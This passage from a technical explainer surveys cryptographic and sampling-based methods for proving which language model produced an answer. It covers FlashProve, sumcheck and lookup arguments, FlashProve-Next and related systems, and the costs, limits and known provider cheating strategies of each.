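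NEAR AI's Stage 1 verdict included no comparable warning. The checklist mainly covers what the operator could do unnoticed, but the attacker used a bug in software that NEAR AI had published. Venice sold the only model that passed every automatic check, and none of those checks covered the key that encrypts the answer.

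## FlashProve: a proof for a 400-billion-parameter model

If a provider proved its answers cryptographically, an intruder like the one at NEAR AI could take over the whole server and read the prompts, but could not produce a valid proof for an answer the model did not give.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains.

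### Commitments and integers

The provider first commits to the weights by hashing them into a Merkle tree with a short root, as in Tinfoil's system, but it expands them with an error-correcting code before hashing. A verifier can then detect a false claim by checking a small number of random positions, as in Merbaum and colleagues' method.

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. The provider therefore needs an integer version of the model. For example, a weight of 0.73 might become 73 with a scale of one hundredth.

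A system that compares only remainders can accept a wrong result. Modulo 7, for example, 15 and 1 have the same remainder, so the system would accept 3 × 5 = 1. The proof must therefore also show that no number in the computation grew large enough for this to happen. Solberg uses a 31-bit prime because small numbers make the prover fast, but a single sum in a large model can reach a quarter of that prime. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime, which leaves more room for large sums.

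The provider then runs the integer model and records every intermediate value. It must also commit to this record before it learns which points the verifier will check.

### A matrix product checked at random points

Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, and the verifier needs a way to check the results without repeating the multiplications. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that the product AB is a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

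The method turns each matrix into a formula. If the rows and columns have the numbers 0 and 1, these formulas give the correct entries:

A(u, k) = 1 + 2u + k

B(k, v) = 5 + 2k + v

C(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv

For instance, A(1, 0) is 3, the first entry in the second row. The formulas also accept numbers other than 0 and 1, which lets the verifier test all the entries at once.

1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say u = 3 and v = 5. The provider's C gives C(3, 5) = 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166.
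2. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum over k, so C(3, 5) should equal A(3, 0) × B(0, 5) + A(3, 1) × B(1, 5). The provider sends the polynomial g(k) = A(3, k) × B(k, 5) = 70 + 24k + 2k². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198.
4. The provider states that A(3, 4) = 11 and B(4, 5) = 18. The verifier confirms that 11 × 18 = 198.

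The verifier now has only the numbers 11 and 18 left to check. If A contains weights, the verifier checks the 11 against the commitment. If B came from an earlier step of the model, the 18 becomes the starting point for checking that step.

Now suppose the provider changes the 50 in C to 51. Then C(3, 5) becomes 181, and the true g no longer has the right sum. The provider could instead send 70 + 39k + 2k², which adds up to 181. But at k = 4 this gives 258, while the true values of A and B give 198. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so the false one passes the check with a probability of at most 2/p. The false C could also agree with the true one at the first random point, again with a probability of at most 2/p. For a 64-bit prime, the two bounds add up to about 2 in 10 quintillion. Proof systems can reduce this by drawing the random points from a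 larger set.

This procedure is called sumcheck. For larger matrices, the verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 for each binary digit of k, so two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 need 12 rounds. Computing their product directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for one inference.

### Lookups for everything else

A model also rounds numbers and computes functions such as exponentials, which sumcheck cannot handle efficiently by itself. For these steps, the two sides agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the provider shows that every pair in its record appears in the table.

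Solberg's system does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the record contains 2, 2 and 5. Then

1/(x − 2) + 1/(x − 2) + 1/(x − 5) = 0/(x − 1) + 2/(x − 2) + 1/(x − 5).

The left side of the equation has a fraction for each recorded value. The right side has a fraction for each table entry, and its numerator is the number of times that entry appears in the record. If the record contained a 3, which isn't in the table, the left side would include 1/(x − 3), and nothing on the right could match it. The verifier tests the equation at a random x.

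Working with remainders causes a problem here too, because p copies of a false value add up to p/(x − 3), which is zero modulo p. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens uses 108 billion lookups, about 50 times its prime, so it splits them into 103 groups, each small enough to prevent this.

The same technique works for rounding and comparisons. To drop the last two digits of 1,234, the provider shows that 1,234 = 12 × 100 + 34 and looks up 34 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 99. To prove that one token scored at least as high as another, the provider shows that the first score minus the second is in a table of non-negative numbers.

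### One file

The verifier starts from the answer and works backwards through the model. Each check leaves a smaller claim about an earlier step, until the only remaining claims are about the prompt, which the verifier has, and the committed data. The provider proves the claims about the committed data together by opening the commitments at random positions.

In the protocol described so far, the verifier keeps sending the provider new random numbers. In practice, both sides compute these numbers by hashing everything the provider has sent up to that point. The provider cannot adapt its data to the numbers, because changing the data changes the numbers. The whole exchange then fits into a single file that anyone can check later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also mixes random values into everything it reveals.

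### From ZKML to OpenLLM

The first sumcheck-based systems for neural networks proved inference for image-recognition models. ZKML, from 2024, translates a model into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. In the same year, zkLLM introduced special methods for attention and lookups, and it handled language models with up to 13 billion weights. Solberg puts zkLLM's proving time at under 15 minutes per inference. The later zkGPT proved inference for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on a CPU.

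Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, argue that these systems covered only a single token or parts of the computation. DeepProve proves every token of an answer, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Lagrange Labs, the company behind much of this work, has released DeepProve as open source. It calls DeepProve the first production-grade system of its kind and says it has generated over 12 million proofs. It also advertises verification in milliseconds, much faster than the times for language models in the paper. The 12 million proofs are weak evidence that DeepProve is ready for language models unless Lagrange Labs shows how many of them were for language models.

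*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into standard operations, each with its own proof method, so a developer can combine existing methods for a new model instead of designing a proof from scratch. The paper reports proofs that are smaller and take less computation to verify than those of earlier systems.

In August 2026, the Israeli company Attestable announced zero-knowledge proofs for large language models. Its published tests cover Gemma 4 31B. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the system has a 16,000-token window and uses integers for matrix products, and Attestable labels its benchmarks, from a single H100, as alpha results.

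Before FlashProve, an open-source system called VerInf had already proved Llama 4 Maverick. The next table compares the two with Sable, Solberg's system.

| | VerInf | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights |
| Prover | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | One H100 GPU |
| Tokens processed | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
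| Proving time | 14.3 hours | 92.5 seconds | 58 seconds alone, about 9 in a batch of 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 141 MB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 19 seconds on one core | 21 seconds on one thread, 17 on 24 |

FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller than VerInf's for the same model. Its reported speed advantage is similar, but part of that comes from running on an H100, which is far more powerful than the DGX Spark used for VerInf.

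### What one FlashProve proof checks

In Anthropic's main test, each request had a window of 1,024 tokens. The proof covered the model's computation on the whole window but checked only the output token directly after the prompt (智东西, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, 2026). The customer learns that the committed integer model gave this token the highest score.

The advertised speed of 110 tokens a second therefore counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In this mode, a batch of 24 requests takes about 223 seconds and yields 24 confirmed output tokens, or one every nine seconds.

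FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply. A single pass through the model produces a prediction at each position, so the extra checks added no measurable time. In this test, the prover confirmed 39.1 reply tokens a second, which suggests that replies filled a little over a third of each window.

Solberg reports that the full-reply mode is also less strict. It doesn't require each token to be the highest-scoring one, which gives a dishonest provider some room to alter individual words. If a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as complete. Solberg's own system also proves that the provider followed the stopping rule and sampled tokens randomly as specified.

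### Setup and commitment

The one-time setup takes about 39 minutes for Maverick. It then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, then an 18.78 MB proof for each request. The 1,024 tokens would take up only about 4 KB as plain text.

The limit of 16 million requests depends on batching. According to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, which is 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. A provider that proved requests one at a time would use up the commitment after 688,127 requests. The limit probably exists because each batch opens a few more positions of the encoded weights, and the random values that hide the weights can cover only a limited number of openings.

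Hiding the weights also makes the commitment harder to interpret. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from an open model's public files, but FlashProve's contains random data, so customers probably cannot recompute it. They can still use it to check that a service runs the model that was evaluated, as in *Attestable Audit*, if they and the evaluator receive proofs under the same commitment. Constantin (2026) lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. After the commitment runs out, the provider would have to show that the new one covers the same weights.

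### Proving only the experts that ran

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one shared expert runs for every token. As a result, only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active for each token.

FlashProve commits to all the weights, but its record of the computation includes only the experts that ran, so the prover's work grows with the 17 billion active parameters. The provider must also prove that the router chose correctly, because otherwise the provider could send tokens to experts the model would not have used. The proof hides which experts ran, but not the model's architecture.

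In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve takes about as long per active weight and token as Sable does with ordinary models, in which every weight is active. With a mixture-of-experts model, Sable takes 6 to 11 times longer than FlashProve. With FlashProve, the effort of proving Maverick's inference is therefore closer to that for an ordinary model with 17 billion weights than for one with 400 billion.

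The model's weights take up about 232 GB at 4 bits, nearly three times the GPU's memory, so FlashProve keeps them in the server's main memory and passes them through the GPU in segments. The prover needs about 290 GB of main memory in total.

Requests in a batch share some of the work of checking the weight commitment. Proving one request takes 58 seconds, and proving 24 together takes 223. If every request adds the same amount of time to a fixed base, the base is about 51 seconds and each request adds about 7. This would give 128 tokens a second for a batch of 64. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a measured speed of 123, although Anthropic marks batches of that size as unreliable on an 80 GB GPU. On this estimate, even an unlimited batch would reach only about 143 tokens a second, so larger batches cannot make proving much cheaper.

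### The baseline for the overhead

The technical report compares FlashProve's GPU time with the GPU time for prefill alone, measured by running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM. Song also describes the baseline as prefill time. 智东西 reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time for the same 24 requests, and about 94 times as much in the comparison with the heaviest load tested. News reports usually describe the overhead as 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, which is a broader baseline.

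Ordinary serving includes generating the answer, which costs more per token than prefill. *DiFR* puts the factor at three to five. If the factor is four, serving a request with 660 prompt tokens and 364 reply tokens costs about twice as much as prefill alone, and the overhead falls from 72 times to about 35. The published figures therefore overstate the overhead for requests with long answers. They also leave out the 24 CPU cores and the large main memory that each proving GPU needs.

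Sable's lower figure of 41 to 50 times uses yet another baseline. It compares proving with Solberg's own software for running the integer model, which is slower than commercial software. Compared with an 8-bit version of the model running on SGLang, the overhead for a 4,096-token request is about 90 times.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, including writing code that people would find hard to audit. So the team stated the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The Lean proofs establish that FlashProve accepts honest proofs, almost never accepts false claims, and reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. According to 杨, the Lean files take up almost 400 MB, or 95% of the repository.

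The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean and is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only what the soundness theorem allows. The other is written in C++ for everyday use. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, though the tests could have missed a bug. A customer could run the Lean verifier on a few proofs, especially those that matter in a dispute.

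Anthropic also says it does not guarantee that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read the definitions and decide whether they express what the customer wants to know. The release includes an interactive tool to help with this.

The prover has not been formally verified. Customers have some protection because the verifier would normally reject a faulty prover's proofs, but the risk to a developer with secret weights is serious. If the prover mixed in its random values incorrectly, its proofs could reveal information about the weights and still pass verification.

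The formal proof that nothing leaks also covers only requests proved one at a time, while the speed of 110 tokens a second requires batches. A developer that wanted the formal guarantee would get about 17.6 tokens a second, and the overhead would rise from 72 times to about 450 times.

### An integer model that nobody serves

FlashProve proves the output of the integer version of Maverick, but commercial hosts run floating-point versions. 智东西 reproduces an example from Anthropic in which the floating-point model gives a cooking time of 7 minutes and the integer model gives 8.

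Solberg reports that the integer model's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, a 50-token answer from an honest 16-bit service would match the integer model at every token only about 3% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because a model tends to predict text it generated itself with more confidence. A check that required every token to match would still reject many honest answers, so the full-reply mode needs a looser criterion.

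A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model. Customers would want to know whether it is as good as the original, but FlashProve did not benchmark its abilities. Results for Sable are encouraging, with its integer versions of two Qwen3 models scoring within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on school mathematics problems. But the provider would also have to give up its current software, which is faster, and random sampling, which FlashProve does not check.

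Song raises a subtler problem for providers that keep their floating-point models. The provider can produce a proof only if the two versions were close enough at each step, which depends on values the proof is supposed to hide. A customer could therefore send enough requests to learn something about the weights from which of them got no proof.

The 1,024-token window is the most obvious restriction. The 5,000-character contract from an earlier example would probably not fit, even without the summary. Longer windows seem possible, since Sable has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens with only 8% more time per token than at 4,096. But Sable ran out of GPU memory at 32,000 tokens, and many commercial models accept hundreds of thousands.

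The customer also needs the complete input to check a proof, so a provider that adds a hidden system prompt would apparently have to disclose it.

Finally, as in Song's design, the proof arrives after the answer. It takes nearly four minutes in a batch of 24, and longer if the GPUs are busy. A company could wait that long before paying a supplier or releasing software, but a person chatting with a model could not.

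Anthropic describes its post as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". FlashProve is a working prototype, and a platform that uses it should expect to maintain the code itself.

### The cost of proving a platform's traffic

OpenRouter handles an estimated 25 trillion tokens a day, or about 289 million a second. At 110 tokens a second per H100, proving every token would take about 2.6 million H100s, and proving one request in a thousand would take about 2,600.

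| | Every request | One request in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 2.6 million | 2,600 |
| Proofs per day | 24 billion | 24 million |
| Proof data per day | 460 petabytes | 460 terabytes |
| CPU cores to verify the proofs | 5.9 million | 5,900 |
| GPU cost per day at $2.50 an hour | $158 million | $158,000 |

These estimates assume that the 25 trillion tokens include prompts and answers, and that every request fills exactly one window of 1,024 tokens. Real requests are often much longer, and FlashProve cannot prove those. The estimates also assume that every model takes as much work per token as Maverick, although the largest models may take more. The GPUs would have to run all day on full batches, with each batch containing requests for only one model. The price of $2.50 an hour is the one Solberg uses for a different GPU.

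At that price, proving costs about $6.30 per million tokens. That could more than double the price of a cheap model, but it would be a small expense for a single important decision.

As with the random checks in *INTELLECT-2*, the provider must not know in advance which requests the customer will pick, so it has to keep a record of all of them. A customer with 10,000 requests a day would ask for ten proofs a day. If the provider used a cheaper model for one request in ten, the sample would include at least one of those requests on 65% of days. If it did so for one request in a hundred, the customer would need about a month of samples to have a 95% chance of including one.

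This calculation assumes that a failed proof means a dishonest answer. If an honest floating-point service also fails a strict check on 7% to 9% of tokens, the customer learns very little from ten proofs a day. A large enough sample could distinguish dishonesty from these honest failures, but the result would only be statistical, like that of tests on answers alone. A failed proof is clear evidence against a particular answer only if the provider serves the same integer model that it proves.

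Proving may come to require much less computation. The organisers of the *AViD Workshop 2026* consider real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years, citing the work of Bing-Jyue Chen and others over the past two years. Proving only a random part of each computation also reduces the work.

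## Proofs that check a random sample of the computation

FlashProve proves every step of a computation. If a customer can afford proofs for only one request in a thousand, they can't be certain about the other 999. Several newer systems instead check a few random pieces of each request's computation.

### Commit first, choose afterwards

These systems share a common procedure.

1. The provider runs the model and records the intermediate values, such as the output of each layer.
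2. It commits to the whole record, for example with a Merkle tree, and sends the short root to the verifier.
3. A random draw picks some pieces of the computation.
4. The provider opens or proves only those pieces, and the verifier checks that each one follows correctly from the values before it.

The order matters because a provider that knew the draw in advance could compute the chosen pieces honestly and invent the rest.

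Suppose the provider has falsified a fraction s of the work. One random draw lands on honest work with probability 1 − s, and k independent draws all do so with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of catching the provider is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k.

| Share of the work falsified | 5 samples | 20 samples | 105 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.998% |
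| 1% | 5% | 18% | 65% |

The formula does not include the size of the model, so a larger model needs no more samples for the same chance of detection. A provider that runs a cheaper model falsifies nearly all of the computation, so a handful of samples is enough to detect it. Falsifying only a small part of the computation is much harder to detect.

### Why retries call for more samples

The table assumes the provider gets only one attempt. When the random numbers come from hashing the provider's own commitments, as in FlashProve, a dishonest provider can see, before it sends anything, which parts of the computation will be checked. If the sample includes falsified work, the provider can change a fabricated value slightly, commit again and get a new sample.

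In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) fabricated one intermediate value in GPT-2, which made two of the 25 pieces that could be sampled false. Checking ten random pieces would catch this 65% of the time. But a provider that could retry escaped detection after three attempts on average, and each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

Song's FlashProve-Next deals with retries by taking more samples. It allows for 2^64 attempts over the lifetime of the service, which is about 18 quintillion, and aims to keep the chance that any of them succeeds below 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The chance that at least one of Q attempts passes is at most Q × (1 − s)^k. Song assigns half of the permitted error to sampling, so the condition is

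2^64 × (1 − s)^k ≤ 2^−41.

If half the work is bad, each sample halves the provider's chance of passing, so k must be 64 + 41 = 105. If a tenth is bad, each sample lowers that chance by only 10%, so k must be 105 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.9), which rounds up to 691. If the provider had only one attempt, 41 samples would be enough in the first case and 270 in the second.

FlashProve-Next draws its samples from three separate pools: the processing of the input, the computation behind the generated text, and the choice of each token. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generation is only about 5% of the work. With a single pool, a provider could write the whole answer with a cheap model and falsify only that 5%. Using three pools brings the totals to 315 and 2,073 samples, and a proof with the larger number costs about 6.6 times as much as one with the smaller.

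The alternative is to take the random number from someone else after the provider has committed. In this mode, FlashProve-Next uses 51 samples per pool, which allows for about a billion attempts and a failure chance of one in a million. Lim and Yong list three requirements for this arrangement. The service must accept exactly one commitment per request, because a provider that registered many could pick a favourable one later. The provider must not choose which public random number applies. The contract must treat a refusal to prove as a failure, because a provider that gets an unfavourable number can refuse to prove anything.

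### Sampled Layerwise Proofs

Lim and Yong work at TrueOpen, which is developing an inference network and intends to use their protocol. Sampled Layerwise Proofs builds on DeepProve's code and divides the model into chunks, most of which cover half a layer. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, has 47 chunks. The provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks, and neighbouring chunks share the same committed values. The provider always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, and also proves a random sample of the other 45.

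The next table gives the cost of checking one TinyLlama computation at different strengths. The last two columns are calculated from the probability that k draws without repetition from 45 chunks miss all b bad ones, which is C(45 − b, k) / C(45, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of catching 1 bad chunk | Chance of catching 23 bad chunks |
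|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ends only) | 62.5 s | 76 KB | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 159 s | 1.3 MB | 4% | 77% |
| 7 | 277 s | 1.8 MB | 11% | 98% |
| 12 | 325 s | 5.1 MB | 22% | 99.98% |
| 47 (all) | 1,256 s | 26 MB | 100% | 100% |

Proving seven chunks took 22% as long as proving all 47. A sample of that size would very likely catch a provider that falsifies half the model, but would probably miss one that falsifies a single chunk. Each row is one measurement with its own random draw, and some chunks take longer to prove than others, so the times are only a rough guide.

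Most of the proving time depends on the model's weights, not the number of tokens. Doubling the context from 8 to 16 tokens raised proving time only from 94.8 to 99 seconds. Lim and Yong therefore packed several requests into one long sequence and blocked attention between them. Proving twelve packed requests took 181.9 seconds, or about 15 seconds each, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. The requests were very short, with at most 16 tokens each, including the answer.

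Twelve requests packed together also share one random sample, so a customer calculating the chance of catching a dishonest provider has to count them as one audit.

The largest test was a single run of Llama-2-70B on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Preparing the model took 5.4 hours. Running it on a context of at most eight tokens took 13.5 hours, because the software computes with large integers on a CPU. Committing to all 163 chunks and proving five of them then took 21 minutes. Verification took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Three of the five chunks were chosen at random from 161, which gave a 1.9% chance of catching a single bad chunk among the 161. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same falsification. Lim and Yong did not prove all 163 chunks or measure how closely the integer version of this model matches the original.

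The first integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it kept too few digits of the values passed between layers. After a fix, its most likely token matched the floating-point model's at about 85% of 334,705 positions. That is a larger gap than Solberg found for FlashProve's integer model.

The prototype lacks several things that a commercial service would need. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they may reveal information about secret weights. The proof system also depends on public parameters derived from a secret that must be destroyed, because anyone who knows it can forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated test parameters themselves, which is fine for measuring speed but not for a commercial service. Their software can accept an outside random number, but the service that records one commitment per request does not exist yet, and they measured their timings without it. The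 prototype does not support mixture-of-experts models.

### FlashProve-Next: checking the model that customers use

FlashProve and Sampled Layerwise Proofs both prove the computation of an integer copy of the model. Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026 to check the floating-point computation that produced the customer's answer. Despite its name, FlashProve-Next is not Anthropic's successor to FlashProve.

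The provider first commits to its real weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. While the model serves customers, the software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention step. The provider commits to this record once the answer is complete. A random draw then selects pieces of the computation to check, with each piece's chance of selection proportional to the amount of computation it requires. The proof recomputes each selected piece from its recorded inputs.

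Rounding makes the recorded output differ slightly from the recomputed one, so the proof needs a tolerance. This can't be a fixed percentage of the output, because the rounding error depends on the size of the inputs, which can be much larger. For example, subtracting 999 from 1,000 leaves only 1. FlashProve-Next calculates a separate limit for each output from the sizes of its inputs and a "rounding contract", which sets the largest error allowed for each type of operation. Every check starts again from recorded values, so the limits don't grow from layer to layer.

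In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest pieces stayed within their limits, although some came within 1% of them. When Song simulated quantising the weights to 8 or 4 bits, every affected multiplication exceeded its limit, usually by a factor of 50 or more.

Errors small enough to pass the check at every layer could still combine to change the final answer. Lim and Yong cite work by Or Zamir, who deliberately built networks in which small deviations at each layer steer the final result. Song treats sabotaged weights as a separate problem. An ordinary model is probably much harder to steer this way, but no theorem rules it out.

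The measurements show that the provider has to make some changes to its serving software, although Song describes it as unmodified. With PyTorch's default settings, an honest server exceeded the rounding contract's error limit by a factor of up to 39, because the software kept too few digits in some long sums. More precise settings reduced throughput by 1% to 3%. The provider also has to use Song's rule for drawing tokens, which reduced throughput by another 4% to 7%. Recording the computation reduced it by 1% to 13% on a model with 4 billion weights. Customers cannot choose their own sampling settings.

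### Hiding the weights from the customer

FlashProve-Next's commitment can serve any number of requests, while FlashProve's can serve only a limited number, because FlashProve-Next checks the encoded weights inside the zero-knowledge proof and the customer never sees their values. The proof also hides the system prompt, the model's hidden reasoning and which layer the random draw selected.

The customer still needs someone to vouch for the committed weights. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, as do Lim and Yong. In this attack, a provider commits to weights that look like a large model but contain mostly zeros or simple patterns. The provider can then produce a valid proof that it ran this model, at a fraction of the expected cost.

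### What the proofs cost so far

| Model | Samples | GPU | Proving time per answer | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer prover | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MB | 11 s |
| Qwen3-4B, newer prover | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MB | 7 s |

The 570 seconds are about 103 times as long as it took to generate the answer on a GPU that served one request at a time and was mostly idle. On the other GPU in the table, vLLM produced 24 times as many tokens per second when it served 32 requests together. Compared with a busy server, the overhead could therefore be thousands of times the generation time. FlashProve checks the entire computation in about 72 times the GPU time of prefill, so sampling has not yet reduced the overhead of proofs here.

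A likely reason is that checking floating-point operations against individual limits takes far more proof work than checking integers. The comparison should improve with larger models, because the number of samples stays the same while ordinary inference takes more work, but Song has not shown this. The run on Qwen3-4B used only six samples, two per pool, so a provider that falsified half the work in one pool would go undetected a quarter of the time. For now, Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers to keep the total overhead below the work of inference itself.

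### What FlashProve-Next permits

At the default setting, the guarantee applies only if at least half the work in a pool is bad. According to Song, a provider can therefore skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the generated tokens, in every answer while still satisfying the condition that the proof establishes.

Protection declines gradually below that threshold. A provider that falsified 10% of one pool would pass 105 samples about once in 64,000 attempts. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt for their own system, and at that speed the provider would succeed after about 13 minutes of retrying. A provider that falsified 1% would pass about one attempt in three. A customer who wants the full guarantee against 10% falsification needs 691 samples per pool.

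Some shortcuts also save computation while producing little work that counts as bad. In one test, Song skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs of the missing layers. Any weight multiplied by zero gives zero, so these pieces passed. This saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the work counted as bad. FlashProve-Next now also counts a piece as bad if it depends on a bad piece up to three steps earlier, which catches this version of the shortcut.

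A more elaborate version blanks out the prompt's intermediate values after the first few layers. Song estimates that it could skip about 70% of the work on the prompt while only 4% counted as bad. Song excludes it from the guarantee because tracing every dependency would make proofs require much more computation. Blanking out these values might also ruin the answer, but nobody has measured that.

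With long prompts, a provider could ignore the tokens that receive the least attention and stay within the rounding limits. At 32,000 tokens, this could save 37% of the computation, or 55% if the software recorded less. These are upper limits because the test assumed the provider knew in advance which tokens to ignore.

Several parts of FlashProve-Next remain unfinished. The newer prover needs 100 GB of main memory for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and it lacks a complete mathematical argument that its proofs hide the weights. Song tested only one component of the proof on a model with 30 billion weights, and that test revealed the weights it checked. Google's TPUs, some newer types of attention and models split across several servers still need their own rounding contracts. A provider cannot yet fully hide its model's architecture.

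### Cheaper checks with stronger assumptions

Three other systems avoid proving the chosen pieces cryptographically, which makes them much faster, but each depends on an assumption that FlashProve-Next does without.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider reveals the values along a random path through the network. The verifier picks one value in the output layer and recomputes it from the committed weights and the previous layer's values. It then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

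Committing to a Llama-2-7B computation took 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying it took 12.4 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB and reveals some of the weights. The older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same machine.

The path test assumes that two models with clearly different outputs also differ in many places inside. Experiments supported this for the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, but the differences were as small as 0.013 in the first layers, so a verifier has to set its rounding tolerance carefully. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records that would pass, and failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. However, if a provider alters a single value in a layer of 4,096, one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. Protection against arbitrary cheating with language models remains an open problem.

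*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) mainly checks the layers that affect the output most. The verifier sometimes picks layers at random, because a provider that could predict the choice could cheat in the others. The paper reports that the method added 0.97% to the provider's time for a ten-second LLaMA2-13B request, and that verification took 0.12% of that time. It detected 96% of the attacks tried, but this is an average over known attacks, and a new attack could succeed more often. The verifier needs the model's weights to recompute the chosen values, which rules out most customers of closed models, and everyone has to trust whoever generated the public parameters.

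The third system replaces the proof with attested hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which covers both inference and fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data). The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and sends the customer hashes of the values between groups of layers. Later, the customer picks some groups, and a CPU enclave at the provider reruns them and reports whether the results match, without revealing the secret weights to the customer.

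Jin and colleagues call the overhead modest. The enclave needs to hold only one group of layers at a time. The GPUs need no confidential mode, so the method could also work with other AI chips. It provides no confidentiality, since the GPUs process the prompt unprotected. It also works only if nobody can break the enclave. A host that had extracted an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, could sign a passing report for every group without rerunning any of them.

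### Attestable's claim to have solved the problem

Sampling would be less useful if full proofs took little compute. When Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, it said it had solved the problem of making zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it described as "considered impossible". The commentary by noze compares this claim with Attestable's technical post, which is more modest.

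According to the technical post, the system proved 53 tokens per second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 tokens per second for a batch of four shorter ones. Proofs were 4 to 8 MB and took less than a second to verify. Attestable expects substantial further optimisation. The system's token limit is a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B normally accepts. One passage gives integer rounding as the only limitation, but another also lists the token limit.

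The speed is plausible. If all 31 billion weights are active, 53 tokens per second is about the same rate per weight as FlashProve reached three months later on the same type of GPU. Anyone can run FlashProve's code, but as of 12 August, noze had found no public software for repeating Attestable's tests, no name for the proof system and no analysis of its soundness. Based on the technical post, Attestable appears to have a promising prototype, but outsiders cannot yet confirm this.

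### Repeated business and single answers

Lim and Yong express the case for sampling as a condition on penalties. Let g be what the provider gains by cheating on a request, a the chance of an audit, p the chance that an audit catches it, and F the penalty. Cheating doesn't pay if

a × p × F > g.

Suppose a provider saves a tenth of a cent per request by running a cheaper model, and the customer audits one request in ten. Nearly every piece of the computation is false, so p is close to 1, and any penalty above one cent is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Losing a regular customer would cost the provider far more. Anchuri and colleagues make the same argument for services with millions of requests, where even a low chance of detection per request soon exposes routine cheating.

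Deterring a provider from falsifying one valuable answer can take a much larger penalty. Suppose someone would pay the provider a million dollars to change the summary of the supplier's contract. The provider could replace one intermediate value and compute everything else correctly, so only one chunk would be false. In the Llama-2-70B test, p would be 1.9%, and the penalty would have to exceed $54 million if the customer audited every request, or $537 million if it audited one in ten. Few contracts include such a penalty, and few providers could pay it.

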